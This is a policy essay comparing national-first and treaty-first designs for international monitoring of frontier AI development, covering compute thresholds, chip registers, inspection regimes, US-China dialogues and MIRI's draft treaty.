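# National First or Treaty First: Two Ways to Build International Monitoring of AI

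## What AI monitoring is, and the two orders in which it can be built

AI monitoring is the regular collection of information about the development, capabilities, use and incidents of AI systems by a body that can act on that information. Most of the policy debate concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of developing them. A few companies, mainly in the United States and China, do that work, but it affects people worldwide. Governments therefore want information about the work inside companies they do not regulate.

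States can build international monitoring of AI in two orders. In a bottom-up design, each state first builds a system to monitor the developers on its own territory, and states later build international arrangements from those systems. In a top-down design, an international agreement first sets the rules and creates the monitoring body, and states then build what it requires. Both designs may well lead to the same result. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) begins with domestic rules and ends with an international agency that audits data centres. LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals, describes another approach, in which key countries regulate AI themselves and count on their rules to shape conduct abroad, without giving priority to any treaty or joint institution. This differs from bottom-up design, in which states go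 on to join their national systems.

### What there is to monitor

Hardware is the easiest target to see because frontier models need many thousands of specialised chips, which sit in data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise governments to track the chips rather than the data centres. Tens of thousands of data centres exist, only a small fraction of them probably house AI chips, and developers are getting better at linking distant sites so that they work as one. New cutting-edge chips come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants, so inspectors could trace them from the factory. Older chips are harder to trace because millions were already in use in 2024, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central register.

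A training run is the long computation that produces a model. Its training compute is the total number of calculations it performs, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Belfield reports that by 2024 several governments had settled on roughly 10²⁶ FLOP as the point where extra scrutiny begins. Regulators like this measure because a company knows how much compute it will use before training starts, but often learns what the model can do only afterwards. Compute is still only a proxy for ability, and it becomes a weaker one as better algorithms achieve the same ability with less compute.

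Monitors can also test model capabilities directly, for instance by measuring how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network. Government bodies called AI security institutes, or in some countries AI safety institutes, do this testing. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Besides a sound test method, testers need a way to know that the model they are testing is the one the company uses.

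Research inside companies leaves the least evidence. A new training method can matter as much as a new data centre, but it may exist only in some code and in the heads of a few employees, so monitors depend on people to tell them about it. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work for a wide range of claims, though they base this on precedent in other fields, not on a trial with AI developers.

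Monitoring also covers deployment, meaning the use of a finished model, and incidents, when something goes wrong. Anyone who copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) can run it elsewhere without being monitored, so Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside one secure data centre and monitoring that centre. For incidents, speed matters more than completeness. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, points to the emergency centre of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, as a template for passing news between governments in a crisis.

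### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

A government can monitor AI even when no one has made a commitment. Verification is narrower and means checking whether a party, here usually a state, keeps a specific commitment. Scher and Thiergart define verification tools as those that give one party more confidence that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that an ideal scheme would also let both sides keep their most important secrets. That condition rules out the simplest method, unrestricted access, because the chips being inspected may hold a company's trade secrets or a ministry's military work.

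Enforcement is what happens to a violator after a violation is found, and international inspectors seldom control it. Wasil notes that the IAEA inspects and reports but leaves punishment to the UN Security Council and individual states. He also cites the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 for breaking the chemical weapons ban. Russia's backing for Syria blocked anything stricter in the Security Council. Scher and Thiergart leave enforcement out of their analysis, so their fairly hopeful view of verification covers only the chance of catching a violator, not of stopping one.

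It matters just as much whether a government is monitoring companies or another government. It can demand documents from companies on its own territory, withhold their licences and take them to court for lying, but it can do none of this to another government. A state is also a far stronger opponent than a company. Scher and Thiergart assume that a cheating state might spend billions of dollars on deceiving inspectors, and they want verification to make a prohibited training run take more than a hundred times as long. A state may pay for methods of concealment that a company would avoid as too expensive. Scher and Thiergart say many of the same tools can be used for both kinds of monitoring, though a seal or chip design that is good enough against a company may fail against an intelligence service with physical access to it.

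### Two rivals and a limit on training compute

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each have several frontier developers and are considering an agreement to ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the threshold that Belfield describes. Before signing, each government needs information about its own companies and about the other side.

| Subject | What each must know about its own companies | What each must know about the other state |
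|---|---|---|
| Chips | How many AI chips they hold, and where | Whether the declared stock is complete |
| Training runs | Which runs are planned or under way, and how large each will be | Whether the declared work accounts for the time the chips were running |
| Models | What models near the limit can do, and so whether the limit sits in the right place | Whether the model on show to inspectors is the real one |
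| Research | Whether new methods get more ability out of less compute | Whether the other side's laboratories have found such methods and kept quiet |
| Authority | Whether the government could halt a company's run | Whether the other government could halt one, and would |

Information about its own companies is useful to A even if the talks collapse. But A's confidence in its own regulator gives B very little assurance, because B may suspect that A's government itself is cheating.

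A rough calculation shows how much of A's computing B would have to account for. Assume that one AI chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, which is about the rate of an Nvidia H100, a common chip of 2023 and 2024. A run of 10²⁷ operations then takes about 700 million chip-hours. If A owns a million such chips, they supply about 8.8 billion chip-hours a year, and one forbidden run would use 8% of that total. B would have to account for 92% of A's chip-hours that year before it could rule out a single violation, and for a larger share if A had more chips or faster ones. A could also split the run between smaller sites. Twenty linked sites of 5,000 chips each could finish it in nine or ten months, if the links did not slow them down.

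Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of its work, and inspectors confirm the entries, perhaps by re-running a sample. The remaining step is to show that the unexplained hours are too few for a violation. Re-running requires a computing facility that both sides trust with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart concede is "a tall order".

B's intelligence services can learn some of this without A's permission, though inspectors would need consent to enter a data centre. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists 12 methods and sorts them partly by whether the suspected party has to consent. Scher and Thiergart doubt that espionage could be the main method, since AI chips look much like other computers from a distance.

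The two states could probably do the inspecting themselves. AMC Insights (2026), which compared inspection arrangements in past treaties, found that 95% of bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors. Multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time, about ten times the bilateral rate. Those treaties dealt with other subjects, and the arrangements states chose may not have worked best, but the pattern suggests that a central agency becomes useful mostly when many states join.

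In the bottom-up order, A and B would each learn about their own companies before the talks, and might then find that they had counted different things. In the top-down order, they would first agree on what counts as a chip or a training run, and each would sign before knowing whether it could do what it had agreed to.

### From an "IAEA for AI" to several institutions

The modern debate took shape in the spring of 2023 around the idea of a top-down international authority. On 22 May, OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that the most advanced efforts would probably need "something like an IAEA", an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment above some threshold of capability or compute. Readers remembered the agency but mostly forgot the steps proposed for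 reaching it. Companies would first adopt parts of its future rules voluntarily, and individual countries would then implement them.

At a press briefing on 12 June, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said he favoured an agency inspired by the IAEA because the IAEA was knowledge-based and had some regulatory functions, but that only member states could create one (United Nations, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*). Global News' *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief* (2023) reported that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, also supported the idea and wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation.

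Objections followed quickly, and Belfield groups them into three: states did not agree on the danger as they had on nuclear weapons, AI is intangible software, and the IAEA had itself failed. He answers the software objection well. Even if the trained model is intangible, training it takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity, and many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each controlled nuclear good. He acknowledges that this answer depends on frontier training staying large and expensive. He is less convincing on agreement about the danger, since he grants that scientists had reached no consensus and looks to future model tests for the evidence.

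By March 2024, the search for a single institution had faded, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The paper forecast a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with no one in overall charge. It argued that AI raises too many separate problems for one body: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing benefits and protecting collective security. Rivalry between the United States and China and the difficulty of ratifying treaties made a universal agency even less likely, in its view. It also named drawbacks of a regime complex, including gaps between institutions and the freedom of dissatisfied states to move to a forum that suits them better. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues had already applied the term to AI in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

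A regime complex consists of several overlapping international bodies, which could all be set up before or after the national systems they rely on, so it differs from a bottom-up design. The Carnegie paper predicts that much regulation will happen at home, but it is about how many international institutions there will be, not whether they or the national systems will come first.

### Three questions that people run together

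People arguing over "national" and "international" monitoring often mix up who acts first, who writes the rules, and how demanding the rules are. A proposal can be national in one of these respects and international in another.

A plan with an international aim can still start with monitoring by national governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would ban training above a strict threshold, an aim about as international as any yet proposed. Yet in its staged plan, the American and Chinese governments begin monitoring AI developments and sharing information before the formal agreement takes effect. Whether a treaty comes before national monitoring is also a separate question from whether it comes before powerful AI. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, criticises what he calls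 "a priori" governance, meaning institutions and treaties that precede powerful AI systems. A treaty could come after those systems and still arrive before any state had a working monitoring system.

Civil aviation is a mixed case, with international rules but national monitoring of companies. States set safety standards together through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, and each state then applies them to its own airlines. As the Carnegie paper points out, ICAO audits the states, not the industry.

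National rules on AI can be stricter than international ones. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021, although the United States, which later rejoined, had not taken it up by early 2024. The Recommendation opposes the use of AI for mass surveillance, but it is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism, whereas China's national rules on generative AI bind the companies they cover.

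Tallberg and colleagues treat the choice between central and scattered institutions as separate from the choice between binding and non-binding law. They also cite a Council of Europe inventory in which international organisations launched 166 AI governance initiatives between 2015 and 2021, against 154 from national authorities. Their international examples include both the non-binding UNESCO text and the EU's AI Act, which carries fines, so the totals measure activity and give little indication of what anyone was required to do.

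## The argument for building national monitoring first

Several authors have defended parts of the case for starting nationally, mostly while writing about something else. Put together, their claims make an argument with five premises:

1. An international inspector depends on national data, legal powers and staff.
2. Negotiators without experts of their own cannot write obligations that anyone can check.
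3. Several national systems, running side by side, reveal which methods work.
4. States will monitor AI developers at home out of self-interest, without having to trust a rival.
5. Political openings for an agreement are short, and they favour tools that already exist.

On this argument, governments should build monitoring from the bottom up. Belfield's sequence follows this order and ends with an international agency, but most of the writers who supply these premises have other outcomes in mind.

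### National data, staff and experiments

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) made an early case for national data and staff. At the time, governments learned about AI mainly by convening experts occasionally, which Whittlestone and Clark thought was too slow. They wanted permanent teams to measure AI systems repeatedly so that officials would notice changes. They argued that contractors could do some of the work, but that governments should set the aims and keep the datasets and tools, because in-house teams work closely with policymakers and can turn to new questions later.

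Face recognition is their most developed example. In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades found that computer vision systems from five companies performed unevenly for people of different genders and skin types. A year later the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that now houses CAISI, tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and found large disparities among them. Gender Shades had used a dataset and a method that NIST had developed. So a government laboratory made the private audit possible and then repeated it on a far larger scale, without needing an international agreement for either.

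However, those systems were on sale, and Whittlestone and Clark did not want governments to see more of a company's work than an ordinary customer could. That limit would leave out most of what matters at the frontier, where a company may have a dangerous model months before any customer does. *The Closing Window* (2026) goes much further and recommends mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, with legal protection for whistleblowers, because otherwise a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) holds that company reports cannot replace outside oversight.

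Whittlestone and Clark say almost nothing about treaties. They mention that comparing countries' AI sectors could aid international coordination, but they do not claim that a national system must come before an agreement. The premise about international inspectors is an inference from their work. An inspector who wants a company's records needs someone to have collected them, and someone with legal power over the company if it refuses to hand them over.

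The idea of learning from several systems comes mainly from Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Ball sees no current path to a global system and advises the United States to focus on domestic governance, in a form that other countries could easily adopt. He thinks narrow windows for cooperation may open, and that the United States will be most likely to use them if it already has practices shown to work.

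The system Ball would export relies on private bodies rather than government monitoring. A public commission would license several of these bodies to set standards and audit developers once a year. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by their users' misuse. If a lenient body overlooked a problem that led to a major harm, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose that protection. Ball wants several such bodies so that different approaches compete. He distrusts a central regulator because industries threatened by AI could lobby it to slow the technology down.

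This idea applies less directly to states than to private bodies. The private bodies Ball describes would compete for the same clients under a commission that could examine all of them. The United States and China have no common overseer, and either may keep its results secret, so governments can learn what works from two national systems only if they share what they find.

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues that the two countries would have something to compare. Technical research on frontier safety is more established in the United States, while Chinese regulators have spent four years building a system of mandatory registration and testing for AI models. Sheehan thinks the United States could learn from how that system works, though he does not want it to copy Chinese regulation, much of which conflicts with American ideas of free speech.

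### Self-interest and short openings

Sheehan also makes the fullest case that states will act without trusting each other. Under his approach, "AI safety in parallel", the American and Chinese governments each reduce the risks from their own developers because they think their national security requires it, whatever the other does. Talks between them are meant to make systems in both countries safer and to let each side see what the other is doing. If officials in one country know nothing about testing in the other, they will assume that the other is racing ahead without any.

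As a hypothetical example of what the two could share, Sheehan describes a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. A government should probably want even its adversary to use it. He expects American officials to find out in detailed talks whether their Chinese counterparts have thought hard about a risk, though he does not expect them to believe a counterpart who claims to take it seriously. The talks give them evidence of competence, but a competent delegation can represent a government that does nothing, and Sheehan concedes that such talks do not guarantee action.

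Self-interest is a less steady motive than this argument implies. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025) describes Chinese policy as alternating between control and growth, depending on how Beijing sees its technological and economic position. A government that feels behind may loosen its monitoring just when a rival most wants it tightened. Ball notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US controls on chip exports to China, had not received the money it needed by early 2025, even though the controls often had bipartisan support in Congress.

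States also monitor for their own reasons. China's early AI rules dealt with how AI creates and spreads information online, which worried the Chinese government more than it would worry anyone abroad. If each state monitors for the harms it fears at home, risks that fall mainly on foreigners may get little attention.

Most of the argument about short openings comes from Leicht, who thinks it is nearly impossible to reach agreements before powerful AI arrives, partly because governments keep changing their minds about what AI is. The EU's AI Act started as technical legislation on a marginal issue. When AI became a mainstream subject, senior politicians took over, saw little reason to trust compromises that officials had reached under different priorities, and almost let the law fail. Leicht expects the same to happen to any treaty that takes years to negotiate.

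Leicht thinks agreements will come as reactions to events, such as an AI-assisted pathogen or an arms race that has become too expensive. His historical model is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which became possible only when Britain could no longer afford to compete and the United States had little need for more ships. National leaders would settle such a deal in a hurry, with whatever advisers they could find. Leicht therefore wants experts to keep narrow proposals "in the drawer", written in language that officials already use, so that leaders can adopt them separately and at short notice. He also wants more AI expertise in countries that might host or mediate the talks, such as Switzerland, Qatar and India.

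These authors could all support a national monitoring programme and then disagree about what to do next. Sheehan treats a binding agreement as a bonus, but admits that parallel action might not be enough. Leicht doubts preventive agreements altogether, so he sees national programmes as preparation for a deal whose timing nobody can predict. Ball hopes that other countries will adopt an American model, and that private bodies will spread it internationally more easily than governments could. Unlike Belfield, none of them is working towards an international inspectorate.

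### The expertise-authority gap

Asia Society's June 2026 briefing, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, provides the most detailed support for the claim that negotiators need their own experts. It describes an expertise-authority gap in both Washington and Beijing, where the officials who can evaluate models are not the ones with the power to act.

In Washington, CAISI has the closest working relationship with the leading developers but cannot stop a release. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the White House, and the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, have more authority over security, but neither specialises in testing how AI models behave. The Treasury has influence with the president because its secretary, Scott Bessent, led the trade negotiations that produced the new dialogue with China, but it does not usually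 work on AI and Bessent's staff is small. The Department of Energy is a partial exception because its nuclear security agency has both technical skill and security clearance, though only for nuclear and radiological risks. It has tested models from the developer Anthropic for those risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024.

China has a similar gap. The Cyberspace Administration of China decides which generative AI services may operate, but its main concern is online information. The Foreign Ministry represents China in international talks but does not have the technical staff, rank or budget to direct other ministries. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions unveiled in February 2025, is a network of institutes. Some of its members do testing, but the association itself does not, which makes it a less natural partner for CAISI than it might seem.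 A Chinese delegation could easily consist of people who can make promises but cannot judge a model, or the reverse.

In the earlier example, two rival states want to ban large training runs. A negotiator who did not know that a developer can split a run between linked sites might accept a separate limit for each site. Inspectors could then find every site within its limit while the banned run went ahead.

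Asia Society also worries about misunderstanding. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot assess a model's safety without access to it, and officials in Washington may interpret this as a request for American technology. If one delegation thinks that safety mainly means cyber defence and the other has come to discuss access for testing, they may end up discussing different subjects.

The problem extends beyond the two capitals. At the end of the Biden administration, the United States sorted countries into three tiers and gave only the top tier unlimited access to its best AI chips. India was placed in the second tier and the EU's members were split between tiers, but neither India nor the EU fought the decision very hard. Leicht takes this as strong evidence that their diplomats did not understand what the chips were worth. The diplomats may also have thought that protest was pointless.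 Still, a foreign ministry that cannot tell whether AI chips matter will struggle to negotiate about them.

### Why the Geneva dialogue did not last

Asia Society's briefing mainly describes institutions, and its evidence that the gap damages diplomacy comes largely from one episode. In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first dialogue on AI. A senior director from the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, led the American delegation with an acting special envoy from the State Department. An official from the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel and the envoy's post both ended with the change of administration in Washington.

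Asia Society attributes this primarily to staffing. It says the channel was run by generalists but needed institutions with technical skill and authority over frontier models. Without such institutions, an endorsement from two presidents created a way to talk but led to no continuing work.

Others describe the American delegation differently. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the United States brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, give a similar account and add that the discussion drifted into politics and trade. The accounts may be compatible, since officials in diplomatic posts could have led a team of technical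 experts. All three describe a Chinese side short of technical experts, which gives some support to the premise about negotiators.

But Singer's account also suggests that Beijing's wish for relief from the chip controls was a cause, and sending more experts would not have changed that. Beijing could have given the same instructions to a delegation full of model testers.

Two other explanations compete with Asia Society's. The simplest is the change of government, since the channel ended when one administration replaced another. The US AI Safety Institute survived the same transition and became CAISI. This fits the idea that institutions with technical work to do outlast diplomatic posts, though Leicht reports that Washington nearly closed the institute by accident. But the institute's survival did not keep a channel to China open. According to Asia Society, American officials, including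 those at CAISI, had still not engaged seriously with China's AI safety specialists by June 2026. CAISI's expertise did not protect it from politics either. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic.

Low trust is the other rival explanation. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) accuses China of taking the benefits of trade agreements while using state power to avoid the obligations. Senator Richard Blumenthal, quoted by Semafor, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought a dialogue would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. A government that believes this has reason to let a dialogue lapse even if the other side can test models well.

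Asia Society accepts much of the point and calls the lack of trust fundamental. It claims only that weak institutions explain why talks can fail to produce cooperation even when leaders want it. The events of 2024 are a poor test of that claim. Biden left office about two months after the Lima meeting, so nobody can know whether better-staffed agencies would have built on it. The change of government probably ended the Geneva channel, but mismatched aims and expertise better explain why it had achieved so little by then.

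The dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed on in May 2026 may be more informative. Singer reports that China has begun to invest more in AI safety. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, Singer adds, has run its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, Whittlestone's co-author and a co-founder of Anthropic, called the results similar to his company's. If the new talks go further than the old ones, greater Chinese expertise will be one plausible reason.

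### What follows from the premises

The two rival states in the earlier example, A and B, have a ban on large training runs. If A has no register of its chips and no legal power to enter its own data centres, B's inspectors have no records to check and nobody who can let them in. Inspections of this sort require some national system.

Some kinds of checks don't require national monitoring. State B could watch state A's power consumption even if A monitored nothing, since *Verification methods for international AI agreements* includes energy monitoring among the methods a state can use alone.

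Even if A's officials can account for every chip-hour, B still has to see the records and believe them, and A has to want an agreement. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* treats political will as what is missing. So national capacity can be necessary for an inspection regime but far from sufficient.

The argument is weakest on timing. Inspectors need national systems in place when inspections start, but governments don't necessarily need them when negotiations start. If negotiations take three years and building a national system takes two, finishing the system first means the whole process takes five years, while doing both at once takes three. The staged plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* allows for this overlap. Governments that wait to negotiate also risk AI advancing faster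 than they can prepare for it.

If governments want obligations that someone can check, the premise about experts gives them a reason to prepare before they negotiate. But they can have experts without a full monitoring system. Singer suggests that the US government bring in specialists from the AI companies, while watching for the companies' own interests. A ban on training runs needs inspectors, but leaders can agree on some things with hardly any technical capacity, as Biden and Xi did in Lima. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither president's commitment depended on the other's, so the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

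Running several national systems side by side is useful but not essential. It would probably lead to better rules, because the methods are still poor. *The Closing Window* notes that work on threat models is at an early stage and that benchmarks often miss important capabilities. But an international body could run its own trials once states had created it.

Self-interest makes national monitoring more likely to happen, which is a good practical reason to begin there, but it has no bearing on whether an international agreement requires national monitoring. Self-interest is also a stronger motive for monitoring than for restraint. A government gains from knowing what its companies can do even if its rival stays ignorant, but it may fall behind if it halts a training run alone. States following their own interests could therefore end up with good information about AI but few limits on its development.

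The premise that openings are short can also support the opposite conclusion. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues for building on the Lima understanding now because cooperation that is possible today may not be possible later. If an opening already exists, a government that spends it on preparation will waste it. If the opening will come with some future crisis, preparation is the better use of the time. Nobody knows which is true, so a government would be unwise to commit all its effort to either approach. Leicht's advice also costs less than a national monitoring system, since he mostly wants text prepared in advance.

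*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues, finds that research and state policy changes made now could reduce the costs and security concerns that hinder later agreements. Scher and Thiergart note that many verification tools would also be useful domestically.

More monitoring capacity can also make agreement harder. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that better analysis helps inspectors catch violations but also lets them infer more of what the other side wants to hide. If a state limits what inspectors can see, opponents of the agreement can use the remaining uncertainty to demand more assurance. Asia Society also warns that Washington is building its system through close cooperation between the government and the leading developers, which strengthens Beijing's impression that American laboratories belong to the national-security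 state. The executive order of June 2026 creates a classified test for deciding which models need government evaluation, and its secrecy makes it poorly suited to be the exportable practice that Ball has in mind.

Talks may also help governments build capacity. Asia Society hopes the new dialogue will push both governments to create the institutions they lack, and thinks it could force China to concentrate its scattered testing work in fewer, stronger bodies. A ministry that has to send someone to a meeting on model testing has a reason to hire a person who understands it. A government that refused to talk until its monitoring system was complete would lose that pressure, and might well build the system more slowly.

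## How treaty-first monitoring regimes would work

Three recent proposals begin with an international agreement, but they describe it in very different levels of detail. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with extinction risk from AI. Scher and three coauthors want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it can be done safely. They start with an international agreement because they think superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months.

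In August 2026, AI Frontiers published a guest commentary proposing "whole-lab inspection", in which the United States and China would each have inspectors working inside the other's AI companies. The reasoning is that reckless development in either country would harm both, and neither can rule it out while they are racing.

The third proposal is *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, published by Uppsala University in June 2026. It grew out of a two-day research event and uses the data on past treaties discussed earlier. The three want a new international inspectorate because hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate and states would find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. They set aside whether governments would agree to the treaty the inspectorate would serve.

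### Members and limits

MIRI's draft agreement gives power to an Executive Council that at first has two members, the United States and China. The Council acts by consensus, and either member can veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which does the daily work. MIRI expects nearly all other states to join eventually. One incentive to join is that members could not normally sell AI chips to states outside the agreement. Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, could take part without signing, much as it now accepts IAEA inspections without belonging to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

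Whole-lab inspection involves only the United States and China. The Uppsala inspectorate would serve a treaty open to many states.

MIRI's draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval, and further training of existing models has a lower limit of 10²³. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that treaty proposals usually set low thresholds. In the proposals they reviewed, regulation starts at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, while the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ and a Biden administration executive order used 10²⁶.

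MIRI's draft sets the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for four years, a training run at the limit would match one that takes 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. The draft therefore also restricts research on methods that would make general-purpose training much more efficient or spread it across unmonitored sites, and on the design of better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal.

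A low limit on training also requires governments to look for small clusters of chips. Under the draft, any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips must be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years to reach the banned amount of computation. They would fit in two ordinary servers, so satellites cannot help find them.

AI Frontiers lists possible limits but gives no numbers for them. Inspectors could stop AI systems from designing their successors unsupervised, cap the time that AI agents work alone, or block the release of a model that gained too much ability in post-training, the tuning that follows the main training run. These rules would cover conduct that a compute limit misses, but negotiators would still have to decide what counts as "too much". Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose no limits because they design only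 the inspectorate.

### What states and companies would declare

Once the treaty is in force, MIRI's draft gives each state 120 days to gather its covered clusters into declared facilities and file a register with the Technical Body. The register lists the chips' location, type, number and, where they exist, serial numbers, and the state must update it at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips needs approval, and the state must give 14 days' notice. A broken chip counts as a working one until the Technical Body certifies its destruction, which prevents a state from writing off chips and quietly repairing them. Before a training run above 10²² FLOP, the state must also report the code, the data and the expected compute.

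Under whole-lab inspection, inspectors would mostly examine a company's records directly instead of relying on its declarations. They would have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. According to AI Frontiers, this would be easy because most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes. The commentary gives no source for that claim, which matters because inspectors cannot read logs that a company never kept.

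To find projects outside the inspected companies, governments would make the leading chip producers hand over their production and sales records. They would then subtract the chips in known projects and look for the rest with satellite images and electricity data. Smuggling has already made part of this record unreliable, because sales records would show that the smuggled chips exist but might give the wrong country. A MIRI paper estimates that between 100,000 and a million H100s have probably been smuggled into China, though it cites no source. Even the lower number matches the total at the twenty linked sites in the earlier example, which was enough for a banned run.

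The Uppsala inspectorate would rely less on what states report about themselves. Its "Global AI Monitoring Network" would collect data on power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with any measurements companies volunteered. Most of this data would come from national agencies or private firms, so a state that wanted to mislead the inspectorate could alter it at the source.

### Who inspects

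Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a permanent international staff. They model the organisation on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), especially its dealings with industry. They model the monitoring network on that of the test-ban treaty's organisation, which has 337 facilities to detect nuclear explosions. Continuous monitoring would come first. Inspectors would visit a site when the data looked odd or a state asked, and would visit the largest facilities routinely. In the Uppsala treaty data, institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did. That evidence concerns nuclear material and explosions, so it gives only weak reason to expect remote monitoring to work on AI training runs.

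The three also propose challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites. Under past treaties, a state normally had to accuse another to start one, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that no state does so when a great power backs the suspect. The three would instead have an unusual pattern of computing trigger the inspection automatically. They leave open how to calibrate the trigger, which is probably the hardest part. An overly sensitive trigger would send inspectors to every new data centre, while a loose one would let a state avoid inspection by staying just below the threshold.

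Under MIRI's draft treaty, a challenge inspection starts with an accusation and needs consensus in the Executive Council, so as written the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. If the Council approves the inspection, the host must open the site within 24 hours. The host has a say over which inspectors come and need not accept more than 20 such visits a year. The draft partly makes up for the veto by having both countries run their own verification with their intelligence services, and the Technical Body must share everything it learns with both.

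The routine checks in MIRI's draft are stricter. Inspectors stay at declared data centres continuously, and chips whose use they cannot verify must be switched off. For each training run above 10²² FLOP, an American and a Chinese inspector must both be at the facility and approve the run in writing before it starts. This applies in every member state, so a university in Brazil would need both signatures for such a run.

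Under whole-lab inspection, each government would send people to sit beside the other's researchers, question them and examine the hardware. AI agents could help by searching company records for possible violations. AI Frontiers cites as a precedent the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases, but those inspectors had much less access than whole-lab inspection requires. As Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched the trucks leave the gate. MIRI adds that the treaty did not let them enter the factory. Inspectors who read a company's code would also learn how to build its product, which is more than a warhead count reveals.

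The commentary answers that spies can steal AI companies' secrets anyway, so inspection would change little. This may be true of individual discoveries, but a spy still has to find them, while an inspector with access to every message could simply search for them.

Any of these inspectorates would struggle to hire. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while a senior engineer in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors would also have to update their methods constantly, since AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

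### What happens after a breach

Only MIRI's draft has a procedure for violations. A state that suspects another of a violation notifies that state and the Council, and the suspected state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks on a training project to military strikes on data centres. A state that wants to leave must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its covered clusters and its chip-making equipment.

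Under the consensus rule, a two-member Council also cannot easily find against one of its own members. The draft therefore lets any state with credible evidence take protective action by itself when other measures have failed, and the other parties promise in advance not to retaliate. The Council reviews the action afterwards. In a dispute between the United States and China, enforcement would therefore depend on one of them attacking the other's data centres and the attacked country keeping its promise not to retaliate. MIRI wrote the threat into the text because it thinks deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences.

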